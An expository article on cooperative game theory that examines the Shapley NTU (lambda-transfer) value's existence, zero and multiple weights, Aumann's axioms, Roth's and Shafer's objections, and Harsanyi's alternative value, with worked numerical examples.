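Yannelis (1983) reports in *Existence and Fairness of Value Allocation without Convex Preferences* that Shapley proved that a value exists in an exchange economy if the set of attainable utilities is convex, closed and bounded. Kohlberg and Neyman give a full proof for games in which each player has finitely many actions. Their games include threats, so they recompute each coalition's lead over the outsiders whenever the weights change. The rest of their argument also applies to the ball game.

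The proof uses a rule for correcting the weights, which we now scale so that they add up to 1. For a given set of weights, let φᵢ be player i's Shapley value, and let yᵢ be the player's weighted payoff at the best outcome. The new weight is

λᵢ + (φᵢ − yᵢ)/(2K),

where K is the size of the largest gain or loss that anyone can experience in the game.

This rule raises the weights of players who get less than their Shapley value and lowers the weights of players who get more. The new weights still add up to 1, because the Shapley values and the weighted payoffs both add up to v(N). The weighted payoff yᵢ is at most Kλᵢ and the Shapley value φᵢ is at least −Kλᵢ, so the rule subtracts at most λᵢ from player i's weight, and no new weight is negative.

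The rule therefore turns each list of weights into another list of the same kind, and small changes in the old weights cause only small changes in the new ones. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At that list, φᵢ equals yᵢ for every player, as the definition requires. If several outcomes tie for the largest weighted sum, the rule gives a set of new lists instead of one. Kohlberg and Neyman use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem because it covers this case, provided that each set is convex. Each set is convex because V(N) is convex.

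Aumann compares the weights to prices and the Shapley value to demand. The correction rule fits this comparison well, since it raises a player's weight when his claim exceeds what he gets, much as a price rises when demand exceeds supply.

In the ball game, K is √2. If we start with a third of the weight on each player, the first correction gives weights of 0.361, 0.361 and 0.278. After ten corrections they are 0.399, 0.399 and 0.202, close to the solution of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that repeated corrections will reach it in every game.

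### What a zero weight means

Fixed-point theorems of this kind need a set that includes its boundary. Here the boundary consists of the lists of weights in which at least one weight is zero, so the proof can't rule out a solution in which some player's utility doesn't count.

For such a player, step 4 would divide by zero. The definition still makes sense if we multiply the payoff by the weight instead, but his payoff then drops out of the equation, which requires only that his Shapley value be 0. This means that on average he adds nothing to the other players' weighted totals.

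Suppose that two players get 0 each without an agreement, and that an agreement can give player 1 anything up to 1 but can't give player 2 more than 0. No positive weights work, because the total would be λ₁ and the Shapley value would give half of it to player 2, who can't gain anything. If player 1's weight is zero, every coalition's total is 0, so both Shapley values are 0 and the condition holds as long as player 2 gets 0. Player 1 could get 1, 0.3 or 0. The definition doesn't require giving him 1, although that is the obvious choice because it leaves player 2 no worse off.

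Rounding off the frontier, the usual remedy for awkward shapes, doesn't settle the question here, because player 1's payoff depends on how the analyst rounds it. Suppose player 2 can gain a tiny amount, so that the frontier becomes x₂ = ε(1 − x₁²) for some small positive ε. Player 1's payoff under the value is then 0.577, however small ε is. If the frontier is x₂ = ε(1 − x₁¹⁰) instead, he gets 0.787. In both cases his weight shrinks towards zero as ε does.

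Aumann calls the meaning of zero weights "murky" and allows only positive weights. He also assumes that V(N) is non-level, which rules out zero weights. According to him, zero weights had played no significant role in economic and political applications by 1983, and in most specific cases one could prove that the weights were positive.

*The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* (1985) establishes conditions under which a value with positive weights exists. It also proves that such a value belongs to the core if the game is cardinal-convex. In these games, the sum of any payoffs that coalition S can secure and any that coalition T can secure is also the sum of some payoffs that their union can secure and some that their overlap can secure. The ball game meets this condition, and its value is in the core. To block it, players 1 and 2 would need more than 0.943 each, so the squares of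 their payoffs would add up to more than 1.77, but they can only secure payoffs whose squares add up to at most 1.

When the weights are for real people, a zero weight is a reason to re-examine the model. It may only mean that the model contains an option like the one above, which benefits one person and can't help anybody else, so it would be a mistake to conclude that this person doesn't matter.

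### Games without a value

Even with zero weights allowed, some games have no value. In Aumann's example, two players can each secure 0 alone. Together, they can secure only payoffs with x₂ < 0 and x₁x₂² ≤ −1, so both payoffs are negative. The frontier includes (−4, −0.5), (−1, −1) and (−0.25, −2).

With two players who can each secure 0, the Shapley value splits the total equally, so their weighted payoffs must be equal. The slope of the frontier at the chosen outcome must then be the same size as the slope of the line from that outcome to the origin. But the frontier's slope has size x₂/(2x₁), which is always half the line's slope of x₂/x₁, so no point on the frontier qualifies.

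With weights of 1 and 2, for example, the best outcome is (−1, −1), and the weighted losses are 1 and 2. An equal split would make each weighted loss 1.5, which means payoffs of (−1.5, −0.75). These aren't feasible, because −1.5 × 0.75² is about −0.84, which is greater than −1. For any other positive weights, player 2's weighted loss at the best outcome is also twice player 1's. Zero weights don't work either, because if one player had no weight, the other would have to get exactly 0, which the players can approach but not reach.

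The existence proof fails here because losses have no limit, so there is no number K to use in the correction rule. Aumann calls the example highly pathological because each player can guarantee himself 0 but can never get 0 as part of the pair. An analyst would have caught the problem before looking for weights by checking whether the pair could do at least as well as its members separately.

A more realistic cause of failure is a feasible set that isn't convex. Suppose two players must choose between payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3) without using lotteries, and each gets 0 if they disagree. Equal weights require (2, 2), which isn't available. The weighted payoffs at (3, 1) are equal only if player 2's weight is three times player 1's, but with those weights (1, 3) has the larger weighted sum. The same problem rules out (1, 3). If the players can toss a coin to choose, each gets an expected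 payoff of 2, and equal weights work.

In markets, people's preferences can cause the same difficulty. Yannelis cites work by Kannai and Mantel on economies in which the set of attainable utilities isn't convex, whatever utility functions represent the traders' preferences. Shafer proved that a value exists even in such economies, by measuring each trader's utility as the smallest income that would make the trader equally well off at given prices. His method relies on being free to choose the whole utility function, so it doesn't help a decision-maker who has already measured people's utilities from their choices between lotteries and can choose only the weights.

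Yannelis dropped the requirement that preferences be convex. He showed that an approximate value always exists, in which each trader gets his Shapley value but total demand may exceed the supply of goods. His limit on the excess grows with the square root of the number of traders, so the shortage per person is small in a market with many traders and no very large fortunes.

### Games with several values

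Kohlberg and Neyman explain that their solution is unique in games with two players or with transferable utility, but that games with three or more players and no side payments may have several solutions. They compare this with exchange economies, in which more than one set of prices can balance supply and demand.

A three-player game shows how this can happen. Each player alone can secure 0. Players 1 and 2 together can secure 7 each. Player 3 and either of the others can secure 5 for player 3 and 0 for his partner. All three together can choose any of these outcomes, with 0 for anyone left out, or another option that gives (6, 6, 2). They can also use lotteries.

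With weights (1, 1, t), the pair {1, 2} has a total of 14, and each pair that includes player 3 has a total of 5t. The total for all three players is the largest of 14, 12 + 2t and 5t. Three values of t pass the test:

| Weights | v({1, 2}) | v({1, 3}) and v({2, 3}) | v(N) | Shapley value | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 14 | 5 | 14 | (6.167, 6.167, 1.667) | (6.167, 6.167, 1.667) |
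| (1, 1, 2) | 14 | 10 | 16 | (6, 6, 4) | (6, 6, 2) |
| (1, 1, 4) | 14 | 20 | 20 | (5.667, 5.667, 8.667) | (5.667, 5.667, 2.167) |

The payoffs in the first row come from a lottery with a 5/6 chance of (6, 6, 2) and a 1/6 chance of (7, 7, 0). Those in the last row come from a lottery with a 17/18 chance of (6, 6, 2) and a 1/18 chance of (0, 0, 5).

Several solutions are possible because player 3's weight affects his Shapley value as well as his payoff. Raising his weight increases the weighted worth of the pairs that include him. This increases his Shapley value, which can then justify the higher weight.

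If zero weights are allowed, there is a fourth solution, (7, 7, 0), with weights (1, 1, 0). Player 3 then gets nothing, because only the other two players' utilities count and he adds nothing to them.

The three positive solutions give similar payoffs, with player 3 getting between 1.67 and 2.17, so the choice among them makes little difference to someone who only wants to divide the gains in this game. But player 3's weight in the last row is four times his weight in the first. If the decision-maker also uses the weights for other choices, which solution she happened to find could matter a great deal.

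It's easy to miss solutions in a numerical search. With only one weight to vary, the safest approach is to try many values and calculate player 3's Shapley value minus his weighted payoff at the best outcome. Whenever this difference changes sign, there is a solution in between:

| Weight on player 3 | Shapley value | Weighted payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 1.5 | 2.833 | 3 | −0.167 |
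| 3 | 6.333 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 12 | 25 | −13 |

The sign changes three times, once for each solution with positive weights. The correction rule from the existence proof isn't enough to find all three. When player 3's weight is between 1 and 2, the difference is negative, so the rule lowers the weight towards 1. Between 2 and 4, the difference is positive, so the rule raises the weight towards 4. Small corrections therefore move away from the solution at 2 unless the search starts exactly there. An equation solver such as Newton's method can find that solution if the search starts close enough.

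With more weights to vary, there is no single difference to plot. The practical approach is to start the search from many sets of weights, including some close to zero, and check each result with the feasibility test in step 5. If every search ends at the same weights, that is good evidence, but not proof, of a single solution. Kohlberg and Neyman point out that the conditions for a solution in the games they study can be written as polynomial equations and inequalities. Algebraic methods can therefore find every solution in principle, but the calculations soon become impractical as the number of players grows.

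Aumann defends multiple values by comparing them to civil law, in which several statutes may apply to a single case and a judge has to choose between them. "Law is multi-valued, not incoherent," he writes. This is a reasonable defence of the value as a set of principles for compromise. But a decision-maker who used the method because she had no basis for choosing weights may still have to choose between (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 4), and the definition has no rule for doing so.

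## Whether the lambda-transfer value is a reasonable compromise

Players who can't transfer utility need a reason to accept the lambda-transfer value, because it is computed as if they could. Aumann tried to justify the value with axioms, which are conditions a sensible rule ought to meet, and proved that no other rule meets them all. Critics looked for games in which the value gives an answer that the players would refuse.

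### Aumann's axioms

The axioms concern a rule that assigns each game a set of payoff lists, called its values. Aumann points out in his abstract that the axioms don't mention the weights. He considers this important because critics had often asked what the weights mean.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | Every game has at least one value. |
| Efficiency | Every value is efficient. |
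| Conditional additivity | If y is a value of one game and z is a value of another, then y + z is a value of the two games added together, provided that it is efficient there. |
| Unanimity | If a coalition earns $1 when it includes every member of a fixed team and nothing otherwise, and can divide its earnings freely, the only value splits the dollar equally within the team. |
| Closure invariance | Adding missing boundary points to the feasible sets changes nothing. |
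| Scale covariance | Multiplying one player's utilities by a positive number multiplies that player's payoff by the same number and leaves the other payoffs alone. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If the group of all players loses some options and smaller coalitions lose none, any value that is still feasible remains a value. |

Most of these axioms come from those for the Shapley value or Nash's solution, but conditional additivity is new. To add two games, we let each coalition secure the sum of any payoff list it can secure in one game and any it can secure in the other. Two outcomes can each be efficient in their own game but have an inefficient sum, because the frontiers may have different slopes at those two points. The players could then all gain by giving up a little in one game to get more in the other. Aumann's axiom therefore requires additivity only when the sum is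 efficient.

He also gives a version of this axiom that is easier to judge. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two games the players play, and the same outcome would be a reasonable compromise in either. It should then also be a reasonable compromise before the toss, unless the players can use the uncertainty to their mutual advantage. This condition can replace conditional additivity if we also assume that adding a constant to a player's utilities adds the same constant to that player's payoff.

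Aumann's theorem covers games that have at least one lambda-transfer value and in which the feasible set of the whole group is convex, smooth and non-level. For these games, the only rule that satisfies all seven axioms is the one that assigns each game its set of lambda-transfer values.

The proof shows how weights appear in a theory that is stated without them. If a rule selects (0.577, 0.667) in the earlier bargaining problem with the frontier x₂ = 1 − x₁², the normal at that point gives weights of 1.155 and 1. Scale covariance lets us multiply player 1's utilities by 1.155, so the outcome becomes (0.667, 0.667) and both weights become 1.

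We now add a game in which the players can pass utility to each other one for one but can't create any. The axioms imply that its only value gives everyone 0. In the combined game, the players can divide a total of 1.333 however they like. The outcome (0.667, 0.667) is still efficient, so conditional additivity makes it a value of the combined game. The combined game is a TU game, so the axioms allow only its Shapley value, which is also (0.667, 0.667).

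A rule that selected (0.5, 0.75) would fail this test. The weights at that point are equal, and adding the same game would let the players divide 1.25 freely. Conditional additivity would then make (0.5, 0.75) a value of a game whose Shapley value is (0.625, 0.625).

The imaginary transfers enter the argument when conditional additivity is applied to the sum of the original game and a game that allows transfers but produces nothing. Aumann credits Shapley with the idea of adding this second game.

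### Doing without irrelevant alternatives

Nash's use of independence of irrelevant alternatives had already drawn criticism. Aumann finds the axiom much more convincing if the value is meant to be a group decision than if it is meant to be an average of possible outcomes, because removing some outcomes could well change the average.

Aumann supports this with a story about a committee of eminent theorists and mathematical economists that had to choose a speaker. After a long discussion, it chose one of three candidates. Aumann then remembered that one of the other two couldn't have come and suggested reopening the discussion. His colleagues thought this was absurd, including one who had recently criticized the axiom after a talk. It's a good example because the members had different interests and could have formed coalitions. But it shows only that people don't want to reopen a decision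 they have made. The committee might have chosen someone else if it had known from the start that one of the candidates was unavailable.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives matters less here than in Nash's theory. Without it, many rules satisfy the remaining six axioms, but Aumann proves that each selects some or all of a game's lambda-transfer values and nothing else. If a game has only one such value, as two-player games do, dropping the axiom makes no difference, so someone who dislikes that value has to reject one of the other axioms.

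### Why corners cause trouble

Both theorems require smoothness. Aumann shows this with the two-player game used earlier to illustrate flat edges, in which x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8 and the value is (4, 2).

Suppose we add the game with value (0, 0) in which the players can only pass utility back and forth. In the combined game, they can reach any payoffs that add up to 6 or less. The values of the two separate games sum to (0, 0) + (4, 2) = (4, 2). This is efficient in the combined game, so conditional additivity requires it to be a value of that game, but the value is (3, 3).

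The problem arises because (4, 2) is the corner where the frontier's two edges meet. Weights of 1 and 2 make it a lambda-transfer value, but it also maximizes the sum with equal weights, so it stays efficient after we add the other game. If the frontiers were smooth, the sum of two lambda-transfer values could be efficient only if both had the same weights, and it would then be a lambda-transfer value of the combined game because the Shapley value is additive.

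Aumann requires smoothness only for the group of all players. But when a council chooses from a list of buildings, his axioms usually support the lambda-transfer value only indirectly, through a similar game with rounded corners.

### A decision rather than a stable outcome

Aumann regards the value as a group decision, a compromise or an arbitrated outcome that is reasonable given the alternatives open to the players and coalitions. He contrasts this with outcomes that are stable in themselves, such as those in the core. On this view, showing that a coalition could block the value doesn't refute it. In a footnote, he says he avoids the word "fair" because of its ethical connotations.

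This view also underlies his comparison of multiple values to overlapping laws. He argues that such a system is coherent because the axioms connect decisions in different games, so that if an arbitrator may decide one case in a certain way, she may decide a related case in a corresponding way.

But coherence between decisions doesn't show that the players in any one game have reason to accept the result.

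### Roth's game

The best-known objection comes from Alvin Roth. In *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (1980), he gave examples in which Shapley's and Harsanyi's solutions both seemed to him highly counterintuitive and inconsistent with rational play.

In his three-player game, each player alone gets 0. Players 1 and 2 can pair up and get 1/2 each. Either of them can instead pair up with player 3 and get p, which is less than 1/2, while player 3 gets 1 − p. Anyone left out gets 0. All three together can choose any of these outcomes or a lottery among them.

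Suppose p is 0.2. With equal weights, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for players 1 and 2, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for each pair that includes player 3, and 1 for all three players. In the lambda-transfer game, each player therefore adds 1 if he arrives second and nothing otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The players can reach (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by a lottery in which the pair {1, 2} forms with probability 7/12 and each of the other two pairs forms with probability 5/24. Player 1 then expects 7/12 × 0.5 + 5/24 × 0.2 = 1/3, and so does player 2. Player 3 expects 10/24 × 0.8 = 1/3. Since (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is feasible, it is a lambda-transfer value.

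No other weights work. If we lower player 3's weight, the best outcome is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives him nothing. But his Shapley value is still positive, because he adds something whenever he joins player 1 or player 2 alone. If we raise his weight, every best outcome puts him in a pair, where his weighted payoff exceeds his Shapley value. Giving players 1 and 2 different weights doesn't help either.

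But players 1 and 2 can get 0.5 each without player 3, and neither can get more in any feasible outcome. Their interests therefore don't conflict, and it is hard to see why they would settle for a third each.

The value doesn't change with p, although the lottery needed to reach it does:

| p | Chance of pair {1, 2} | Chance of each pair with player 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.663 | 0.168 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
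| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.208 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.278 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

In the last row, the limiting case, all three players are in the same position, so a third each is the obvious answer. In the first row, player 3 can offer a partner almost nothing. The lambda-transfer game is the same in both rows because it depends only on the pair's total, as if player 3 could share his 0.99.

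Aumann's axioms don't strictly cover this game, because its frontier has corners, including one at (0.5, 0.5, 0). We can avoid this problem by enlarging the feasible set very slightly, so that the frontier stays flat at that point and curves away smoothly beyond it. Suppose that (0.5, 0.5, 0) is a value of this rounded game, and add the game in which players can only transfer utility to each other. The outcome is still efficient, so conditional additivity makes it a value of the combined game. But every pair can now divide 1 freely, so the players are in identical positions and the axioms allow only equal shares. Anyone who thinks that players 1 and 2 should get 0.5 each in the rounded game therefore has to reject either conditional additivity or the equal division.

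Conditional additivity is the easier axiom to reject. When p = 0.2, player 3 can offer a partner only 0.2 in the original game. With transfers, he can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4, which gives players 1 and 2 a real reason to deal with him. The axiom's condition is that the old outcome is still efficient for the whole group, which leaves out what pairs can achieve in the new game.

### Traders with nothing to sell

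Wayne Shafer published a similar objection in 1980, based on markets instead of abstract payoffs. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984) restate and extend his example in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*.

There are two goods, x and y. Trader 1 owns one unit of x, trader 2 owns one unit of y, and trader 3 owns nothing. In one version of the example, traders 1 and 2 both have the utility function (½√x + ½√y)², so they want a mixture of the goods. Trader 3 has the utility function (x + y)/2, so he doesn't care about the mixture.

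With equal weights, the totals are:

| Coalition | Largest total utility |
|---|---|
| Trader 1 or trader 2 alone | 0.25 |
| Trader 3 alone | 0 |
| Traders 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Trader 3 and one of the others | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 |

Trader 3 adds 0.25 if he arrives second and nothing otherwise. His Shapley value is therefore a third of 0.25, or about 0.083, and each of the others gets about 0.458. The traders can reach these payoffs by giving trader 3 a twelfth of each good and dividing the rest equally between the other two. But traders 1 and 2 could trade without him and get 0.5 each, so they can block this allocation.

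Trader 3 gets his share because he is better at turning a single good into utility. If he takes trader 1's entire unit of x, the pair's total rises from 0.25 to 0.5, but trader 1 ends up with nothing because trader 3 has no goods to give him in return. As in Roth's game, the larger total would help trader 1 only if trader 3 could transfer some of his utility back.

An arbitrator might want to give something to a person who owns nothing, but the lambda-transfer value wouldn't be a good way to do it. If trader 3 still owned nothing but had the same tastes as the others, he would add nothing to any coalition, and with equal weights he would get nothing.

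This economy also has other lambda-transfer values. If trader 3's weight is 0.4, taking trader 1's unit of x would produce a weighted utility of only 0.2, less than the 0.25 trader 1 gets by keeping it. Trader 3 then adds nothing to any coalition and gets nothing, while the other two get 0.5 each. This outcome also passes the test, so whether trader 3 gets a share depends on which weights the analyst happens to find.

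Shafer added a fourth trader, identical to trader 3 but with a weight of zero. Trader 3 still got his share, but the fourth trader got nothing. Shafer left open whether identical traders could get different payoffs when all the weights are positive, and Scafuri and Yannelis showed that they can. In the version above, weights of 1 for the first three traders and 0.4 for the fourth give trader 3 a payoff of 0.083 and the fourth trader 0.

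They conclude that this casts doubt on reading the weights as meaningful comparisons of utility. It's hard to disagree, at least when the weights come from a single solution. The twins have the same tastes and endowment, so nothing about them explains why one twin's utility should count two and a half times as much as the other's.

Scafuri and Yannelis also note that Aumann doesn't assume a general symmetry axiom, and argue that nobody could impose one if the game is to determine the weights. An arbitrator could still discard solutions that treat identical people differently, but that wouldn't determine whether the twins in this example get anything. She could give them equal weights of 1, in which case each gets about 0.042, or equal weights of 0.4, in which case both get nothing.

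These oddities may matter less in very large markets. Hart reports that in a perfectly competitive economy, every value allocation is also a competitive equilibrium, an allocation that results when everyone trades at market prices. In such an equilibrium, a trader who owns nothing can't buy anything, and identical traders do equally well. However, Scafuri and Yannelis point out that the proofs that value allocations approach equilibria as a market grows assume equal treatment of identical traders. In 1984, they considered it an open question whether the result holds without that assumption.

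### Prediction, arbitration and expected gain

The argument over these examples lasted several years. By November 1981, Roth had written a rejoinder to Aumann, *Some further thoughts on the NTU value and related matters*. Aumann (1985) commented on Roth's and Shafer's examples in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, which appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica* as his axioms. In July 1986 the journal printed a reply by Roth (1986) and a rejoinder by Aumann (1986) under the same main title. Hart writes in his survey that the truth, "if there is such a thing", lies somewhere in between.

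Whether the value is a reasonable compromise is hard to judge partly because Roth's objection and Aumann's axioms concern different uses of it. Roth asked whether rational players would reach the outcome it gives. Aumann's case for the axioms, especially independence of irrelevant alternatives, is strongest when someone uses the value to decide on the players' behalf.

As a prediction, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would make sense only if players 1 and 2 might fail to form a coalition. Player 1 might accept an offer from player 3 because he fears player 2 will accept one first and leave him with nothing. Whether this fear is reasonable depends on how the players meet and what they can promise.

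Harsanyi (1980) argued in *Comments on Roth's Paper* that cooperative solutions in general often run into such difficulties. He argued that the best way to avoid them is to analyze the game with a noncooperative bargaining model, which specifies who can make which offers and when.

A simple model of this kind shows how much depends on p. Suppose two players meet at random and can either make a final agreement or walk away. If they walk away, another pair meets at random, and the players lose nothing by waiting.

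If p is 0.2, player 1 should refuse player 3 even if he is certain that player 2 would accept player 3. If he always refuses, he has an even chance of meeting player 2 before player 3 does, so his expected payoff is 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 he would get from player 3. Player 2 should refuse for the same reason, so the two of them eventually meet and get 0.5 each.

If p is 0.4, the fear can be self-fulfilling. If player 1 expects player 2 to accept an offer from player 3, waiting is worth only 0.3 to him, so he should accept 0.4. If he expects player 2 to refuse, he should refuse too and wait for 0.5. The expected payoffs are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) if both accept and (0.5, 0.5, 0) if both refuse. Neither outcome gives each player a third. If players 1 and 2 can talk beforehand, they have good reason to agree to refuse.

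In this model, Roth's prediction is right when p is small, and also when p is larger if players 1 and 2 can coordinate. Harsanyi's remedy gives definite answers, but they depend on the details of the model. Cooperative game theory leaves out those details so that its solutions can apply when nobody knows them.

Hart describes a value as an advance evaluation of a player's expected payoffs. This might seem to justify the value's result in Roth's game, since nobody knows beforehand which pair will form. Aumann is wary of treating the value as an average in NTU games, because an average of efficient outcomes is usually inefficient when the frontier curves. In Roth's game, however, the three outcomes lie on a flat part of the frontier, so their averages are efficient too.

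But an expected payoff also depends on probabilities. When p is 0.01, the value requires player 3 to end up in a pair about a third of the time. In each of those cases, player 1 or player 2 takes 0.01 instead of waiting for 0.5. The game gives us no reason to expect them to do so, so the value isn't a convincing measure of what the players can expect.

Roth's example is less decisive for arbitration, because an arbitrator who can impose an outcome doesn't have to worry that players 1 and 2 will leave. She might choose (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) because every outcome in the lottery has the same total utility and she prefers equal shares. But then she is assuming that a unit of utility matters equally for each player, when she was using the method to find out how to compare their utilities. If she instead appeals to what each pair could get, she has to explain why player 3's hypothetical transfers should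 count as much as an agreement that players 1 and 2 could actually make.

Players 1 and 2 would each lose a sixth by agreeing to arbitration, so they have reason to refuse it if they can. Aumann's view therefore applies best when the decision-maker already controls the outcome.

One can reject the value in these examples and still accept another solution that uses weights. Roth had also criticized Harsanyi's solution, but Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, computed it for Roth's and Shafer's examples and reported that the difficulties "disappear". In his later survey, Hart suggests that Shapley's value gives the group of all players a more prominent role, while Harsanyi's solution takes the intermediate coalitions as seriously as that group.

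Roth's game also raises a problem for someone who wants only the weights. Equal weights give the same total for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and for every other lottery among the three pairs, so a decision-maker who adopts them can still choose the outcome that players 1 and 2 prefer. But if she then uses the same weights for other decisions, player 3's utility will count as much as theirs because he could have shared their gains if utility were transferable, even though in the actual game it is not.

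## Harsanyi's value and the consistent value on the same game

In Roth's game, players 1 and 2 get a third each instead of a half, because Shapley's rule counts player 3's earnings as if he could share them. Two other values avoid this assumption. Harsanyi published his value in 1963, and the game theorists Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen developed the consistent value around 1990. Both agree with the Shapley value in TU games and with Nash's solution for two players, and both involve utility weights. In Roth's game they give quite different payoffs.

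### Harsanyi's dividends

In Harsanyi's model, every coalition gives each of its members a dividend, which is the same for all of them when measured in weighted utility. A player's payoff in a coalition is the sum of his dividends from that coalition and from every smaller coalition within it that he belongs to. Dividends can be negative, in which case each member gives up the same weighted amount.

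Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the formal definition. It requires a payoff list x(S) for every coalition S, a dividend d(S) for every coalition and a weight for every player, such that:

1. x(S) lies on the boundary of V(S), so S cannot give all its members more.
2. λᵢxᵢ(S) = Σ d(T) for every member i of S, where the sum runs over all coalitions T inside S that contain i.
3. x(N) has the largest weighted sum in V(N).

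The Harsanyi value is x(N). The first two conditions give a result for any positive weights, and the third tests whether those weights are right.

In Roth's game, each player gets 0 alone, players 1 and 2 get 0.5 each as a pair, and player 3 gets 1 − p in a pair while his partner gets p. With p = 0.2 and equal weights, the dividends are:

| Coalition | Dividend to each member | Reason |
|---|---|---|
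| Any single player | 0 | A player alone gets 0 |
| {1, 2} | 0.5 | Each member can get 0.5 |
| {1, 3} | 0.2 | Player 1 can't get more than 0.2 |
| {2, 3} | 0.2 | Player 2 can't get more than 0.2 |
| All three | −0.267 | The pairs' dividends add up to 1.8, but the total is only 1 |

Players 1 and 2 each get 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.267 = 0.433, and player 3 gets 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.267 = 0.133. For any p below a half, the same steps give a final dividend of −4p/3 and payoffs of (1/2 − p/3, 1/2 − p/3, 2p/3).

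The players can reach (0.433, 0.433, 0.133) by a lottery in which the pair {1, 2} forms with probability 5/6 and each of the other pairs with probability 1/12. Every outcome in the lottery has a total of 1, the most the group can achieve, so equal weights pass the test, but no other positive weights do. If player 3's weight were lower, for example, the only best outcome would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives player 3 nothing, but his dividends would still total more than 0.

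Hart describes a shorter calculation that he developed with the economist Andreu Mas-Colell. It assigns each coalition a single number, its potential, and gives each player the amount by which the group's potential falls if he leaves. In Roth's game with equal weights, the potentials are 0 for single players, 0.5 for {1, 2} and 0.2 for each of the other pairs. If the whole group's potential is P, the payoffs are P − 0.2, P − 0.2 and P − 0.5. These must add up to 1, so P is 0.633, which gives the same payoffs as before.

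Harsanyi's value can also be defined without dividends. *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca, 2018) uses a definition that Myerson introduced in 1980, based on balanced contributions. For any two players in a coalition, each player's leaving must change the other's weighted payoff by the same amount. In Roth's game, player 1's payoff rises from 0.433 to 0.5 if player 3 leaves, and player 3's rises from 0.133 to 0.2 if player 1 leaves, a gain of 0.067 in each case.

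### What a coalition can share

Harsanyi's value is also the Shapley value of a TU game, but not of the lambda-transfer game. In Harsanyi's game, a coalition's total is the weighted sum of its members' payoffs when it distributes its dividends, which may be less than the largest weighted sum it can secure. In Roth's game with p = 0.2, the pair {1, 3} has a total of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 under Shapley's rule but 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 under Harsanyi's, because player 3 can't pass any of his 0.8 to player 1. The totals for {1, 2} and for the whole group are 1 under both rules.

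Hart's 1985 paper on Roth's and Shafer's examples reports "much agreement" between Harsanyi's solution and what Hart would intuitively expect. That is broadly right for Roth's game, where player 3's share is 0.007 when p is 0.01 and grows to a third as p approaches a half. But players 1 and 2 can get 0.5 each without him, so they would still block the outcome.

Shafer's difficulty disappears. In the version with three traders, traders 1 and 2 each have 0.25 alone and gain another 0.25 by trading with each other. If trader 3 takes any of trader 1's good, trader 1 ends up below 0.25, so traders 1 and 3 can't both gain and their dividend is 0. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A fourth trader identical to trader 3 would also get 0, so the two no longer get different payoffs.

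Ju and Vidal-Puga, in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, use an example in which Shapley's rule gives player 3 too little instead of too much. Player 1 has coffee beans and prefers his coffee sweet, player 2 has water, and player 3 has sugar. All three can secure any payoffs that add up to 1. Without sugar, players 1 and 2 can only secure payoffs with 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and every other coalition gets 0. Suppose also that nobody's payoff can be negative.

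With equal weights, the largest sum that players 1 and 2 can secure without sugar is 1, which they get by giving player 2 all the coffee. The sugar then seems to add nothing, and the lambda-transfer value is (0.5, 0.5, 0). But players 1 and 2 can't get 0.5 each without sugar, since 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 is 1.5. They need player 3's sugar for this outcome, yet he gets nothing for it. Harsanyi's rule credits them with only a third each, the most they can share equally without him. All three then split the remaining third equally, so the payoffs are (0.444, 0.444, 0.111).

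A weakness of Harsanyi's rule is that coalitions may have to waste utility to equalize gains. In Roth's game, the pair {1, 3} reaches its equal division only if player 3 throws away 0.6, which a real pair would keep because discarding it doesn't benefit player 1. The calculation is possible because the sets V(S) are comprehensive. Salamanca notes that theorists usually consider this assumption innocuous when players have no private information. In this game, though, it determines how much credit player 3 gets for his outside options.

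### The same axioms for every coalition

Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, showed that Harsanyi's solution follows from axioms that look the same as Aumann's. The difference is that Aumann's axioms apply to the final payoffs, while Hart's apply to a list of payoffs for every coalition. This changes the content of three axioms:

| Axiom | Aumann's version | Hart's version |
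|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The outcome is efficient for the whole group. | Each coalition's payoffs are efficient for that coalition. |
| Conditional additivity | Solutions of two games add up if the sum is efficient for the whole group. | They add up if the sum is efficient for every coalition. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The whole group may lose options it didn't choose. | Any coalition may lose options it didn't choose. |

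The argument that forced equal shares in Roth's game relied on adding a game of pure transfers. It fails under the new version of conditional additivity. Harsanyi's solution gives the pair {1, 3} the payoffs (0.2, 0.2). Once transfers are possible, the pair can divide a total of 1, so (0.2, 0.2) is no longer efficient. Hart's axiom therefore doesn't apply, and we can't use it to conclude anything about the original game.

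The third axiom also requires more in Hart's version. Suppose player 3 could get at most 0.2 in a pair instead of 0.8, but the whole group's options stayed the same. Harsanyi's solution wouldn't change, because the pairs never used the extra 0.6. The lambda-transfer value would change from a third each to (0.433, 0.433, 0.133), the same payoffs as Harsanyi's.

Someone who worries that hypothetical transfers give player 3 too much credit has a good reason to prefer Hart's version. But Hart's version also requires a view about what every coalition should get, including coalitions that will never form. Hart says Shapley's value may suit large games better. In large markets, Harsanyi's value and the core can give completely different outcomes.

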